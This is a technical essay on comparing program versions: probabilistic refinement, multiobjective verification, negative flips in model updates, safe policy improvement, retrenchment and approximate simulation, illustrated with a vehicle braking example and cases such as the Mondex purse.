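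The order matters for a demon as well. In McIver and Morgan's example, a demon sets x to one of two values, a fair coin sets y, and the goal is x = y. If the demon chooses first, the goal succeeds with probability ½, but if the coin lands first, the demon can always make x and y differ. This settles one case of the advice to move at random in a lost nim position, where 4 matches are left and the right move depends on Opponent's habit. If Opponent has already settled on an unknown habit, a random move wins with probability ½, while either fixed move guarantees nothing. Random play guarantees nothing either if Opponent reacts to the move.

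### Decision processes and rewards

Planners and engineers often describe such problems as Markov decision processes, which have a set of states, each with a reward and some available actions. Each action leads to the next state with known probabilities. A scheduler, or policy, is a strategy for picking actions, and it determines the expected total reward from each starting state.

In *J-P*, Batz, Kaminski and colleagues (2024) turn a program into a decision process whose states record the values of the variables and the part of the program still to run. They prove that the demonic rule computes the lowest expected reward over all schedulers, and the angelic rule the highest. The proof uses Bellman's equations, by which the value of a state is its own reward plus the average value of the next state under the best (or worst) action. These equations can have several solutions, since setting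 every value to infinity always solves them. The right solution is the smallest one, which can be approached by starting from 0 everywhere and applying the equations repeatedly. The new proof drops the assumption in earlier theorems that all rewards are finite, which fails even for the expected running time of a simple random walk.

In these terms, T refines S if T's lowest expected reward is at least as high as S's for every possible reward on the final states. Optimising a policy usually means raising the expected value of one reward. Most changes that do so are not refinements, because they lower the expected value of some other reward.

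The same work shows that there may be no best scheduler for maximising expected reward. Suppose a player may wait as long as it likes and then collect one point for each step it waited. Waiting longer always earns more points, but a player who waits forever collects nothing, so the angelic value is infinite and no scheduler reaches it. However, some scheduler that looks only at the current state always achieves the lowest expected reward.

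Refinement also helps with the computation. Programs called probabilistic model checkers calculate rewards by going through all the states, which becomes impossible as the number of states grows. McIver (2006), in *Quantitative refinement and model checking for the analysis of probabilistic systems*, used probabilistic refinement to replace a system with a simpler abstraction before giving it to the model checker PRISM. The case study was about wireless devices that wait a random time before sending again.

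### Several goals at once

One can also choose a short list of expectations, rather than considering all of them or only one. *Multiobjective Preexpectation Reasoning for Probabilistic Programs* (Verscht, Mertens and colleagues, 2026) extends the calculus to work backwards with sets. For each starting state, its rules compute all the combinations of averages that some strategy can achieve or come arbitrarily close to, instead of a single number.

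The main example is a robot that has to travel 5 cells within 5 units of time. Each step takes one unit. A fast step covers two cells and breaks the robot with probability 0.3, and a slow step covers one and breaks it with probability 0.05. A breakdown during the step that reaches the goal does no harm, so every good strategy ends with a fast step. Three fixed strategies are optimal, meaning that no strategy improves one average without lowering the other.

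| Strategy | Average time left | Chance of arriving |
|---|---|---|
| Slow, slow, slow, fast | 1.29 | 85.7% |
| Fast, slow, fast | 2.64 | 66.5% |
| Fast, fast, fast | 2.81 | 49.0% |

The robot can also choose its strategy at random at the start. If it follows the first strategy with probability 0.4 and the second otherwise, it averages 2.10 units of time left and arrives with probability 74%. No fixed strategy achieves this combination. Verscht and colleagues prove that the ordinary calculus, applied to a weighted sum of the goals, gives the highest value of that sum over the whole set. They can therefore find each of the three strategies by solving a problem with one goal, given suitable weights. They checked all their theorems in Lean, and Anthropic's model Claude Fable 5 proposed the invariant for the robot's loop.

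The robot example also shows how a chosen quantity can reward the wrong thing. The second strategy takes its risky step first. Going slow, fast, fast has the same chance of arriving but leaves only 2.39 units on average. The second strategy leaves more because "time left" also counts when the robot breaks down, and a robot that breaks down early has more time left.

If the vehicle's two goals are speed and stopping in time, 18 m/s is a poor choice. A controller that picks 20 m/s stops in time with the same probability, 0.9. One that picks 17 or 20 m/s with equal probability averages 18.5 m/s and stops in time with probability 0.95, which is better than 18 m/s on both goals.

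The weighted sum cannot single out some optimal combinations, because any weights that make them optimal also make other points optimal. It can still come arbitrarily close to them when the averages are finite. So far, the method also handles only goals to be maximised and programs without an opponent.

### What verifiers can prove

Schröer, Batz and colleagues (2026), in *Caesar*, describe a verifier that they have developed over five years. The user writes a program, an expectation, a bound on its average and rules for any loops. Caesar turns these into a formula about real numbers and passes it to a solver. It proves lower and upper bounds, and a program may contain both demonic and angelic choices. One example is a protocol that sends a file over an unreliable channel, with a limited number of attempts for each packet. If each attempt fails with probability 0.01, the proved limit on the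 chance of failure for n packets and t attempts is

1 − (1 − 0.01ᵗ)ⁿ

For 100 packets this is about 1% with two attempts and 0.01% with three, so the designers can see how much difference a third attempt makes. Each proof covers only the expectation the user chose. No verifier can succeed on every program, since even deciding whether a probabilistic program finishes with probability 1 is harder than the halting problem.

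The formulas can also grow too fast. Suppose a program goes through an array and flips a coin for each positive entry. A formula that lists every case doubles in length with each entry, and for 20 entries it has more than a million cases. But the answer may depend only on how many entries are positive. *Scalable Probabilistic Program Verification via Typed Extended Decision Diagrams* (Basgöze, Batz and colleagues, 2026) presents a tool that stores the cases in a diagram and merges equal ones, so the diagram's size grows with the square of the array's length. The tool verified a network protocol with 25 participants and array programs with hundreds of entries, where earlier tools reached 5 in both cases. Caesar was faster on most small problems. The benchmarks are still algorithms and protocols much smaller than the libraries in the crash-freedom proofs of 2026.

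Choices among infinitely many options need other methods, because a program cannot compare the branches one by one. *Quantifier Elimination and Craig Interpolation, Quantitatively* (Batz, Katoen and Orhan, 2025) gives an algorithm that computes the exact lowest and highest averages for loop-free programs with linear arithmetic. In its example, two players stand at different points on a line. The first player names any distance and moves by it only if a fair coin lands heads, and then the second player does the same. The highest probability that they end up together is ¾. The first player aims for the second player's position. If the move succeeds, the second player names 0. If it fails, the second player aims for the first and succeeds half the time. The algorithm does not cover a controller that may pick any real speed, because the stopping rule contains v².

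### What has to be known first

All these results start from given probabilities. If the engineers know only that weak brakes occur between 5% and 20% of the time, they can model the brakes as

b := (5 @ 0.95 | 4 @ 0.05) ⊓ b := (5 @ 0.8 | 4 @ 0.2)

The guarantee for 18 m/s then falls to 0.8, and it holds even if the true share varies from run to run within that range. If engineers know nothing about the share, the model is b := 5 ⊓ b := 4 and the guarantee for 18 m/s is 0. The guarantee for 17 m/s is 1 in every case. Engineers usually estimate such figures from data, which adds further error. Demonic choice lets them include what they don't know in the model, but widening the range can weaken what they can prove.

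Someone also has to choose which quantities to average, and leaving one out can change a ranking. If only speed and stopping are counted, 20 m/s is better than 18 m/s. But when the brakes are weak, a vehicle that started at 18 m/s reaches the end of its 40 metres at 2 m/s, while one that started at 20 m/s is still moving at almost 9 m/s. If impact speed is also counted, 20 m/s is no longer better than 18 m/s.

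## Why is a higher score not a refinement?

Engineers who train a component usually accept a new version because it scores higher on a test. This ranking of programs by one number is a performance order, and it has advantages over refinement. Any two programs have scores, so a team can always compare them, whereas refinement leaves most pairs unordered, including speeds of 17 and 18 m/s with uncertain brakes. Scoring also requires only examples with known answers, not a full specification. Retraining nearly always changes some answers, so a team that required P ⊑ P′ could hardly ever update a model.

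The drawback is that an average can rise while some results get worse.

### One hundred road scenes

Suppose the vehicle has a model trained to label a camera image "clear" if at least 40 metres are free and "blocked" otherwise. The controller sets the speed to 20 m/s for "clear" and 10 m/s for "blocked". Engineers test an old and a new model on 100 recorded scenes.

| Old model | New model | Scenes |
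|---|---|---|
| right | right | 87 |
| right | wrong | 3 |
| wrong | right | 8 |
| wrong | wrong | 2 |

The old model is right on 90 scenes and the new one on 95. The new model fixes 8 scenes and breaks 3. It does not refine the old model, because the old model was certain to give the right answer on those 3 scenes and the new one gets them wrong. Strict refinement would also rule out the 8 fixes, since it preserves wrong answers as well as right ones.

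A weaker comparison than refinement is useful because wrong answers are not worth preserving. In *Program Derivation by Correctness Enhancements*, Diallo, Ghardallou and colleagues (2016) define a program's competence domain as the set of starting states from which it meets a given specification. For deterministic programs, P′ is "more correct" than P if its competence domain includes all of P's. They show that P′ refines P exactly when P′ is more correct for every specification, so being more correct for one specification is a weaker requirement than refinement. In their example, x must end as the sum of x and y. The old program adds 1 to x and subtracts 1 from y until y is 0. The assignment x := x + y is more correct, but it does not refine the old program because it leaves y unchanged.

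By this comparison, the 8 repairs are improvements, but they don't offset the 3 broken scenes, so neither model is more correct than the other.

Benabdelali, Labed Jilani and colleagues (2018), in *Programming Without Refinement*, note that a more correct program is at least as reliable under every probability distribution over the starting states. The converse also holds, because if P succeeds from some state where P′ fails, a distribution that always picks that state ranks P higher. A program is therefore more correct exactly when it scores at least as well on every possible mix of cases, while a test score covers only one mix. If the 3 broken scenes are the only ones in the test with wet roads at night, such scenes make up 3% of the test. In a region where they make up 20% of driving, and the other scenes keep their proportions, the old model would be right 91.8% of the time and the new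 one 78.4%. The old model scores higher once wet-road night scenes exceed 7.6% of driving.

The score also counts all errors equally. Suppose all 10 of the old model's errors were "blocked" on a clear road, which only causes delay, and the 3 new errors are "clear" on a blocked road. Then the old model satisfies the specification "if the road is blocked, answer 'blocked'" on all 100 scenes, and the model with the higher score does not.

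Diallo and colleagues propose developing programs by making them steadily more correct. Benabdelali and colleagues do this for whole-number square roots, which is the same problem as finding the highest safe whole speed. The program v := 0 is right only when s = 0. Counting up until v² reaches s is right for every perfect square, and stepping back by one after overshooting makes it right for every s. Each version runs, and each is right for every starting state that the previous version got right. Training a model also produces a series of programs that run, usually with rising scores, but ordinary training doesn't guarantee that a later version will still get right everything an earlier one did.

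### Better parts in worse systems

Because refinement is monotonic, replacing a part with a refinement of it preserves every guarantee of the surrounding system. A higher score does not ensure this. Suppose a controller reads a distance m from a trained sensor model and sets v to the square root of 10m, so that the vehicle needs exactly m metres to stop. The old model always reads 5 metres too low. The new one is off by only 2 metres, but it reads too high half of the time. With 40 metres free, the vehicle needs 35 metres to stop with the old model and sometimes 42 with the new one. The average error has fallen, but the vehicle is no longer safe, because its safety depended on the reading never being too high, which the average error does not measure.

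Similar failures happen in real systems. *On Human Intellect and Machine Failures* (2016) describes "non-monotonic error" in image-captioning software, where better output from one component does not guarantee better captions. *Feature Interactions on Steroids* (2021) discusses an example in which the object detector had wrongly listed a computer. When someone corrected the detector's output by hand, the caption got worse, describing a teddy bear sitting on a keyboard. The corrected detector gives different output for the same image, so it does not refine the old one and monotonicity does not apply.

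Improving one model can make later models worse even after they are retrained, as Wu, Guo and colleagues (2021) showed in *Fixes That Fail*. They observed this in a realistic system that detects cars and pedestrians from stereo images. *The Optimization Paradox in Clinical AI Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) reports the same problem in medical diagnosis. A system that used the best-scoring component for each step had poor diagnostic results compared with other combinations, which the researchers traced to information getting lost between components.

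### What updates break in practice

A negative flip is a case that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong. *Positive-Congruent Training* (2020) counts negative flips as a share of all cases, which gives 3% for the road scenes. Other researchers divide by the number of cases the old model got right, which gives 3.3%. Prediction churn is the share of all answers that change, for better or worse, and here it is 11%.

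Two models' accuracy scores only loosely limit their churn, the share of cases on which they differ. According to *Predictive Churn with the Set of Good Models* (2024), models with 90% and 91% accuracy can differ on anything from 1% to 19% of cases. *On the Reproducibility of Neural Network Predictions* (2021) proves that churn is at most the sum of the two error rates. Negative flips, the cases that the old model got right and the new one gets wrong, have a tighter limit because they cannot exceed the new model's errors. A new model with 95% accuracy can have broken at most 5 of the 100 scenes, whereas one with 40% accuracy could have broken many more.

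*No Universal Signal Predicts Sample-Level LLM Regression under Version Updates* (Sheng and Lu, 2026) counts negative flips in five updates of small open-weight language models. The table shows some of the results.

| Update | Test | Accuracy gain (points) | Right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 2.1 | 365 of 1,245 (29.3%) |
| Qwen 2.5 to 3 | School maths (GSM8K) | 3.1 | 31 of 1,196 (2.6%) |
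| Gemma 1.1 to 2 | Multiple choice (MMLU-Pro) | 14.2 | 217 of 880 (24.7%) |
| Llama 3 to 3.1 | Harder maths (MATH) | 23.6 | 228 of 1,139 (20.0%) |
| Mistral 0.2 to 0.3 | Harder maths (MATH) | 1.8 | 248 of 449 (55.2%) |

The multiple-choice figures probably overstate the loss of ability. The models had to answer without reasoning first, and Qwen 2.5 was right on only about 41% of the questions, so some of its right answers must have been lucky guesses. The old model had low confidence on most of the multiple-choice questions that flipped. Low confidence explained flips less well in maths and code.

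Sheng and Lu also tried sending the riskiest 10% of requests back to the old model. Only one of the three cases they reported showed a clear gain (1.8 points), because going back to the old model also loses answers that only the new one gets right.

Newer commercial models show the same pattern. In *The Impact of Backbone Evolution on LLM-Based Relevance Assessments*, Yu, Zuccon and Leelanupab (2026) gave successive versions of Gemini, GPT, Qwen and Llama the same instructions for grading how well a passage answers a search query, and compared the grades with human ones. With a simple prompt, the update from Gemini 3.7 Flash to 3.8 Flash turned 2.3% of grades from right to wrong, and the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini turned 28.0%. (They describe these figures as shares of the old model's correct grades, but GPT Mini's accuracy fell by about 21 points from 58%, which is possible only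 if 28.0% is a share of all grades.) When they ran the Gemini Flash models three times to check for random variation, overall accuracy hardly moved. Individual grades may still have changed between runs, so some of the 2.3% could be noise.

Coding agents, which change software on request, often break things that already worked. *Built on Broken Assumptions (BOBA)* (2026) gave ten models chains of requests to change the same code. For every model, the most common first failure was to carry out the request but break something else. This made up 37% to 55% of first failures, though the figures are approximate because other language models assigned the categories. In most of these cases a test of existing behaviour failed, so a team that ran the old tests would have noticed the problem.

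The callers can also be people. Bansal, Nushi and colleagues (2019), in *A Case for Backward Compatibility for Human-AI Teams*, paid online workers to sort objects with advice from a program that was right 80% of the time. Accepting right advice earned 4 cents and accepting wrong advice cost 16 cents. Workers could instead have the answer computed, which was always right but earned nothing. Always accepting the advice also earned nothing on average, so workers made money only by learning where the program failed, for example on blue squares. Halfway through 150 rounds, some workers got a version that was right 85% of the time but made new errors. They did worse than workers who kept the old version, because they had to relearn when to trust the program. Workers whose update added no new errors did better.

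Bansal and colleagues call an update globally compatible if it is right wherever the old version was right, which is the same condition as being more correct. A locally compatible update only has to keep the right answers that a particular user trusts. Such users are like callers who rely on more than the specification.

Developers can train models to reduce flips. Bansal and colleagues added a penalty for new errors and could often make updates more compatible with little loss of accuracy, although full compatibility reduced accuracy more. *Multimodal Abstention That Preserves Acquired Correct Answers* (2026) describes an earlier method that starts with a limit on negative flips, possibly zero, and then relaxes it into a training goal. A strict limit would be an acceptance rule, but the relaxed goal only makes training favour models that meet the limit.

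### A score as a specification

The best reply to all this is that "at least 90% correct on distribution D" is itself a specification. The probabilistic calculus can express it in the same way as it did for nim players. Let r be 1 if the model's answer is right and 0 if it is wrong:

Score90 = (r := 1 @ 0.9 | (r := 0 ⊓ r := 1) @ 0.1)

A model M can be compared with Score90 using a program that draws a scene from D, runs M on it, sets r, and discards the scene and the answer. This program refines Score90 exactly when M is right on at least 90% of D. If D gives the 100 scenes equal weight, both models meet that threshold, so replacing one with the other is acceptable under an ordinary specification.

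I think this reply is correct, but its guarantee is narrow. The guarantee applies to M and D combined, with r as the only visible result. Monotonicity therefore covers only programs that draw their scenes from D and use only r, such as one that counts errors over a year. It doesn't cover the speed controller, which acts on the answer for the current scene, because the specification guarantees nothing about any particular scene.

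The team also has to find out whether M meets the specification, and usually it can only take samples from D. Suppose the model is right on 95% of 1,000 independent cases. Hoeffding's inequality limits how far an observed average is likely to be from the true one. With confidence 1 − δ, the true accuracy is at least

observed accuracy − √(ln(1/δ) / 2n)

For n = 1,000 and δ = 0.01, the margin is 0.048, so the true accuracy is at least 90.2% with 99% confidence, which narrowly supports the claim of 90%. With 100 cases, the margin is 0.152 and the lower bound is 79.8%, so the table of 100 scenes does not show that either model meets Score90 on the road.

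The 99% means that if the team repeated the whole procedure many times with fresh samples, at most 1 result in 100 would be too optimistic. The formula also assumes that the team did not use the test cases to choose the model. If it tries 20 candidates on the same cases and keeps the best, it has to divide δ by 20, and the limit falls to 88.8%. A system that rewrites itself and scores each version on the same test has this problem at every step. The limit applies only to the distribution that the test cases came from, so a team that collected its 1,000 scenes in summer has no limit for winter roads.

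A small gap between two versions may also be noise. *Language models can notice an impossible engineering problem* (2026) repeated two comparisons between model versions about a day later, and only one of the gaps held up. Showing that negative flips are rare also takes a large sample. If the new model breaks none of 1,000 cases, the true rate is below 0.46% with 99% confidence, but a vehicle that makes thousands of decisions a day could still make several errors in that time.

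### Safe policy improvement

In reinforcement learning, where a program learns from rewards, researchers have built an acceptance rule on such bounds. Safe policy improvement starts from an old policy, called the baseline, and a fixed record of what happened when it ran. The task is to find a new policy π that is probably not much worse than the baseline π_b:

Pr(value of π ≥ value of π_b − ζ) ≥ 1 − δ

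The value is the average total reward from the start state, with later rewards counting for less. The team chooses δ, and ζ is the loss it is willing to risk.

Laroche, Trichelair and Tachet des Combes (2017), in *Safe Policy Improvement with Baseline Bootstrapping*, count how often each action occurs in each state in the recorded data. If the count is below a threshold, the new policy must take that action in that state with the same probability as the baseline. It gives the remaining probability to whichever action above the threshold looks best in a model estimated from the data.

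For example, suppose that with 40 metres free, a baseline policy picks 10 m/s 50% of the time, 15 m/s 45% of the time and 20 m/s 5% of the time. If the record has plenty of data for the two lower speeds but not for 20 m/s, the new policy still picks 20 m/s 5% of the time, even if the few examples of it look bad. It picks the better of the two lower speeds the other 95% of the time. A variant that can drop such actions did better in most of the experiments, but the proof doesn't cover it.

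The proof assumes a finite number of states, rewards within known limits and an environment that follows the same probabilities after the update as before. It can also need an enormous amount of data. If all actions are to be open to change, every action in every state must occur at least

8·Vmax² / (ζ²(1−γ)²) · ln(2·|X|·|A|·2^|X| / δ)

times, where |X| and |A| are the numbers of states and actions, Vmax is the largest possible value and γ is the weight of a reward one step later. The researchers' first test used a grid of 25 states with 4 actions and γ = 0.95. For a ζ of a tenth of Vmax and δ = 0.01, the formula asks for about 8.7 million examples of each action in each state. In practice, researchers treat the threshold as a setting to tune. They then calculate what loss the proof still allows, or rely on experiments. Laroche and colleagues repeated theirs 100,000 times and found that their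 method beat the alternatives both on average and in the worst 1% of runs.

*Data-Efficient Safe Policy Improvement Using Parametric Structure* (Engelen, Pérez and Suilen, 2025) later cut the data needed for the same guarantee by several orders of magnitude. It combines examples from states that share an unknown probability. If worn brakes fail equally often on every street, for instance, data from all streets can count together. The paper also uses two methods to rule out useless actions beforehand.

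Delgrange, Avalos and Röpke (2025), in *Deep SPI*, study policies that keep learning while they run, using a learned model of their surroundings. This model can be badly wrong about situations the old policy rarely visited, with little effect on its average error, and a new policy may then visit them often. They therefore limit how much each update can change the probability of any action, for example to between half and one and a half times what it was. They prove that under this limit the policy's value rises steadily towards the best possible one, if the numbers of states and actions are finite and the policy can take every action. On 57 Atari games, their practical algorithm matched or beat strong existing methods.

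Other researchers use the same idea to choose between finished policies. A rule in *Policy Learning with Abstention* (2025) adopts the new policy only if the lower confidence bound on its improvement is above zero. In more than 2,000 simulated repetitions, it switched mistakenly at most 5% of the time. *Efficient Best-of-N policy evaluation for inference-time alignment* (2026) applies a similar rule to language models that generate several answers and return the one with the highest score. If the data don't show that generating more answers helps, the system goes back to generating one.

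These methods give a team good grounds for replacing a policy, but they compare policies only on expected reward, so the new policy may be worse on anything the reward leaves out. They also don't use "safe" in its usual sense. Galesloot, Rhemrev and Jansen (2026), in *Robust Probabilistic Shielding for Safe Offline Reinforcement Learning*, point out that the approach assumes the baseline is safe and sets no lower bound on the new policy's safety. If the baseline crashes once in 1,000 trips, a new policy that crashes as often or more can still pass by gaining enough reward elsewhere. The paper adds a separate safety requirement that limits the actions the new policy may take.

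### Tasks for which nobody can write the postcondition

Some tasks have no usable specification. Nobody has a formula over pixels that is true exactly when a picture shows a particular person's face, and nobody can list every piece of good advice. For such tasks, people's judgements of examples take the place of the postcondition. A team can estimate how often a model agrees with those judgements, but how much a high rate of agreement means depends on the quality of the judges and the examples.

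Developers can often write down part of the requirement, such as that advice about medicines must never recommend more than the listed maximum dose. *Risk-based test framework for LLM features in regulated software* (2026) proposes rerunning a fixed set of tests whenever the model, the prompt or the underlying documents change. The tests check for broken constraints, such as new factual errors or weaker refusals, but allow the wording to change. Useless advice that breaks none of the constraints would still pass.

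*AI Assurance* (2026) calls a prompt a behavioural specification, but warns that a new model may interpret it differently. Yu and colleagues also tested a more detailed method, in which the model grades a passage by answering a fixed list of questions. This method made the update from Gemini 2.5 Flash to 3.5 Flash less reliable, with 11.5% of grades going from right to wrong, compared with 4.8% for the simple prompt. It made the update from GPT-4o Mini to GPT-5 Mini more reliable, reducing the figure from 28.0% to 11.5%. The effect of a prompt therefore depends on the model that processes it, unlike the meaning of a specification in the calculus, which is the same for every program checked against it.

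## What can be proved about a component that never fully meets its specification?

Some components have an exact specification that they can never fully meet. The stopping rule, v² ≤ 10d, uses the true free distance d, but a real controller has only the reading m from a distance sensor. Suppose the sensor can read up to 2 metres too long. With 38 metres free, it may show 40, and a controller that sets v = √(10m) then allows 20 m/s. At that speed the vehicle needs 40 metres to stop, so it overruns by 2 metres.

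This controller does not refine the stopping rule, and neither does one that overruns by 50 metres, although the second is much more dangerous. Two weaker relations can distinguish them. Retrenchment lets a component break its specification in ways that the developers have written down and proved. Approximate refinement requires a component to stay within a fixed distance of what the specification allows.

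### Writing the departure down

Richard Banach and Michael Poppleton introduced retrenchment in 1998. It modifies the step-by-step simulation proof used in data refinement, where a relation R links the states of the specification to those of the component. Let Spec(a, i, a′, o) mean that the specification allows a step from state a with input i to state a′ with output o, and let Comp(c, j, c′, p) mean the same for the component. (Here a prime marks the state after a step.) A forward simulation proof must show that

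R(a, c) ∧ Comp(c, j, c′, p) ⇒ ∃a′ · Spec(a, j, a′, p) ∧ R(a′, c′)

where ∃ means "there is".

The obligation for retrenchment, as Banach, Poppleton and colleagues (2007) give it in *Engineering and theoretical underpinnings of retrenchment*, is

R(a, c) ∧ W(i, j, a, c) ∧ Comp(c, j, c′, p)
⇒ ∃a′, o · Spec(a, i, a′, o) ∧ ((R(a′, c′) ∧ O(o, p)) ∨ C(a′, c′, o, p, i, j, a, c))

W is the "within" clause, which limits the situations that the proof covers and can link two different kinds of input. O relates the outputs when all goes well. C is the "concedes" clause, or concession, which describes what may happen otherwise. The concession can refer to everything before and after the step, so it can state when the component departs from the specification and by how much. As in refinement, a second obligation requires every starting state of the component to match one of the specification's.

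If W only requires the inputs to be equal, O only requires the outputs to be equal and C is "false", the obligation becomes an ordinary simulation proof. Many useful retrenchments have a concession that matters in only a few situations, and Banach and colleagues describe these as "like refinement except round the edges".

### The 2-metre overrun as a concession

The speed controller remembers nothing between decisions, so there are no states to match and R can be "true". Its input is the reading m and its output is the speed p. The specification's input is the true distance d, and its output o is any speed with o² ≤ 10d. The other clauses are:

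- W: m ≤ d + 2
- O: o = p
- C: d < p²/10 ≤ d + 2

Since p²/10 is the braking distance, C means that the vehicle overruns by at most 2 metres. The proof has two cases. If m ≤ d, then p² = 10m ≤ 10d, so the specification allows the same speed and O holds. If m > d, the braking distance is m, which is at most d + 2 by W. Then C holds, and the specification's own step can be any allowed speed, such as 0.

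The same calculation gives a limit on collision speed. After braking for d metres, the square of the vehicle's speed is p² − 10d, which equals 10(m − d) and is at most 20. The vehicle therefore hits an obstacle at no more than about 4.5 m/s, whatever the distance. A team could use this limit as the concession, and bumper designers would probably find it more useful than a distance.

The strict alternative is to assume that every reading is 2 metres too long. The controller then sets v to the square root of 10(m − 2), or to 0 if the reading is below 2 metres. By W, m − 2 is at most d, so v² ≤ 10d and the controller refines the stopping rule wherever W holds. The table shows the disadvantage of this approach.

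| Reading (m) | Speed if the controller trusts the reading (m/s) | Speed if it subtracts 2 metres (m/s) |
|---|---|---|
| 40 | 20.0 | 19.5 |
| 10 | 10.0 | 8.9 |
| 4 | 6.3 | 4.5 |
| 2 | 4.5 | 0 |

At 40 metres the strict controller is clearly better, since it is only half a metre per second slower and never overruns. At short range the difference in speed is much larger, and the strict controller cannot park close to a wall because it stops as soon as the reading falls to 2 metres. For parking, a team might prefer a concession with a very low speed limit.

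Both proofs depend on W. If dirt on the sensor makes it read 5 metres too long, neither of them applies.

### What happens after a concession

A simulation proof covers runs of any length because each step ends with R true. After a concession, R may be false, and the proof obligation then does not cover the next step. The speed controller avoids this problem only because it has no memory.

Banach and colleagues illustrate the problem with a store of numbers. The specification is a bag that can hold any amount, and the component is a queue that holds at most ten. When a user adds a number to a full queue, the queue reports "full" and enters an overflow state, while the bag gains an eleventh number. The concession describes this mismatch. The user then resets the queue, which empties it, but the bag has no reset operation, so no single step takes it from eleven numbers to the matching empty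 state. Taking a number from an empty queue is a different problem. The empty bag allows no step, and a concession needs one to compare with, so the within clause has to exclude this case.

A retrenchment proof therefore covers single steps. Claims about whole runs need a separate argument, which Banach and colleagues expect developers to construct case by case.

### An electronic purse with a finite counter

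The best-known application is to Mondex, a smartcard for electronic money that a team at NatWest bank developed in the 1990s. Its developers proved by hand that the card's design refines an abstract model of secure payments, and the card was among the first products to reach E6, the highest level of the ITSEC security standard. To make the proof work, they treated some parts of the card as ideal, for instance by assuming that its transaction numbers could grow without limit.

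In *Retrenching the Purse*, Banach, Poppleton and colleagues added a model with a finite counter and linked it to the original by a retrenchment. Its concession is that when the finite counter reaches its maximum, it stops and the card returns a "purse blocked" message, while the ideal counter continues.

They then estimated when the counter would run out. It goes up by a random amount, about 10 on average, so that attackers cannot learn anything from it. Someone who pays 100 times a day uses up about 1,000 numbers a day, which they rounded up to a million a year. A 16-bit counter would run out within a couple of months, but a 32-bit counter would last about 4,000 years. With a 32-bit counter, the concession can therefore occur in theory, but not during the life of a card.

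A more serious idealisation involved the log of failed payments that each card keeps. The card deletes this log when it receives a code confirming that a central archive has a copy. The original proof assumed that different logs always have different codes, but the real card computes the code with a hash function, so two logs can share one. In the retrenched model, the concession is that a card may delete a log that the archive does not hold, and the money recorded there is lost for good. The original developers had argued informally that this was unlikely enough to accept. The concession makes this possible loss part of the model, though it gives no figure for how often it happens.

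Banach and colleagues did this work after the card was certified. It is good evidence that retrenchment can describe how a real product departs from its proof, but it does not show that the method would have helped the developers build the card.

### Staying within a distance

Many components depart from their specification a little at nearly every step. For these components, a concession would apply almost all the time, and the proof would cover hardly any runs. A better approach is to allow the small difference in R itself.

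Girard and Pappas (2007), in *Approximation Metrics for Discrete and Continuous Systems*, define approximate simulation for systems whose outputs have a distance between them. A relation R is an approximate simulation with precision ε if two things hold for every pair of related states:

- Their outputs differ by at most ε.
- For each step that the first system can take, the second can take a step with the same label, such as the same input, to a state that is again related.

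With ε = 0 this is exact simulation. Every step restores R, so the outputs stay within ε of each other throughout a run of any length.

Suppose a reference controller moves a vehicle's speed halfway towards a target every second, and the real motor adds an error of up to 0.5 m/s each time. If the real and reference speeds differ by e m/s before a step, they differ by at most e/2 + 0.5 m/s after it. If e is at most 1, the new difference is also at most 1 m/s. The relation "the speeds differ by at most 1 m/s" is therefore an approximate simulation with precision 1 m/s.

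This is enough to prove a strict limit. If the reference controller never exceeds 19 m/s, the real vehicle never exceeds 20 m/s. Girard and Pappas use the same reasoning to check a system's safety on a simpler one. If the simpler system's outputs always stay more than ε from the unsafe ones, the original system is safe too.

A single ε does not suit every system. *Graded Refinement, Retrenchment, and Simulation* (2023) studies a control system that protects buildings during earthquakes. The system's behaviour can be close to an ideal model at some times and far from it at others. An ε large enough for the worst moments of an earthquake would be nearly useless the rest of the time, so the paper combines refinement and retrenchment in one framework with degrees of conformance.

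### How errors add up

Unlike exact refinements, approximate refinements lose precision when chained. Girard and Pappas prove that if one system approximates a second with precision ε₁, and the second approximates a third with precision ε₂, then the first approximates the third with precision ε₁ + ε₂. The differences between successive neural networks add up in the same way.

Errors can also build up inside a single run. In the motor example they stay small because moving halfway to the target halves any earlier difference. If the controller instead added a fixed change to the current speed, the difference could grow by 0.5 m/s every second and no ε would work. In general, suppose that one step multiplies an existing difference by at most L and adds at most ε. After n steps the difference is at most

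ε · (Lⁿ − 1)/(L − 1)

or n·ε if L = 1. The result depends heavily on L.

| L | Limit after 10 steps | Limit after 50 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 2.0 ε | 2.0 ε |
| 1 | 10 ε | 50 ε |
| 1.1 | 15.9 ε | 1,164 ε |

Girard and Pappas show that if two systems run side by side and synchronise on shared events, replacing each with an approximation gives an approximation of the whole. Often, however, one part's output is another's input, so *Compositional Approximately Bisimilar Abstractions of Interconnected Systems* (2022) uses a definition that allows a mismatch in the inputs as well as the outputs.

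Some larger programs make any tolerance useless. Suppose one applies the emergency brake whenever the speed is above 20 m/s. If a reference controller holds the speed at 20 m/s and an approximation holds it at 20.01 m/s, only the approximation triggers the brake. An exact refinement can be used in any larger program, but an approximation can be used safely only in programs that do not magnify small differences too much.

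A component can also match its reference exactly at each step except with a small probability p. Over n steps, the probability of any disagreement is at most n·p. Suppose the sensor reads more than 2 metres too long once in 100,000 readings, independently each time, and the controller takes ten readings a second. It takes 36,000 readings in an hour, and the chance that at least one violates the within clause is about 30%.

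### Neural networks that imitate a controller

Engineers use both ideas when they replace a slow controller with a fast neural network. In model predictive control, a computer repeatedly plans the next several actions by solving an optimisation problem, carries out the first and plans again. This works well but can take too long on a small chip, so engineers train a network to imitate the planner's choices. No network imitates the planner perfectly, as *Learning the NMPC with Stability Guarantees* (2026) notes, so the useful question is how large the error can be.

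Alsmeier, Pfefferkorn and Findeisen (2026), in *Certified Neural Approximation of Robust Nonlinear Model Predictive Control*, choose the largest allowed error ε first. They then design the planner so that its guarantees would still hold if every action were off by up to ε. It must keep each action at least ε inside the real limits. It must also keep the predicted state n steps ahead inside its limits by a margin of

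ε · Lᵤ · (Lₓⁿ − 1)/(Lₓ − 1)

where Lₓ limits how much a step can magnify a difference in the state, and Lᵤ how strongly an error in the action affects the next state. This is the earlier formula for growing errors, used as a safety margin. It is also the strict alternative from the sensor example, where the controller subtracted 2 metres in advance. The network never matches the planner exactly, but if its error stays below ε, it obeys the real limits in full.

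It remains to prove that the error stays below ε everywhere, although the network has seen only some states in training. Let ε_D be its largest error on the training examples. Suppose that moving one unit away from a state changes the planner's action by at most L₁ and the network's by at most L₂. At a distance r from the nearest example, the error is then at most

ε_D + (L₁ + L₂)·r

The training examples therefore have to be so dense that r never exceeds (ε − ε_D)/(L₁ + L₂).

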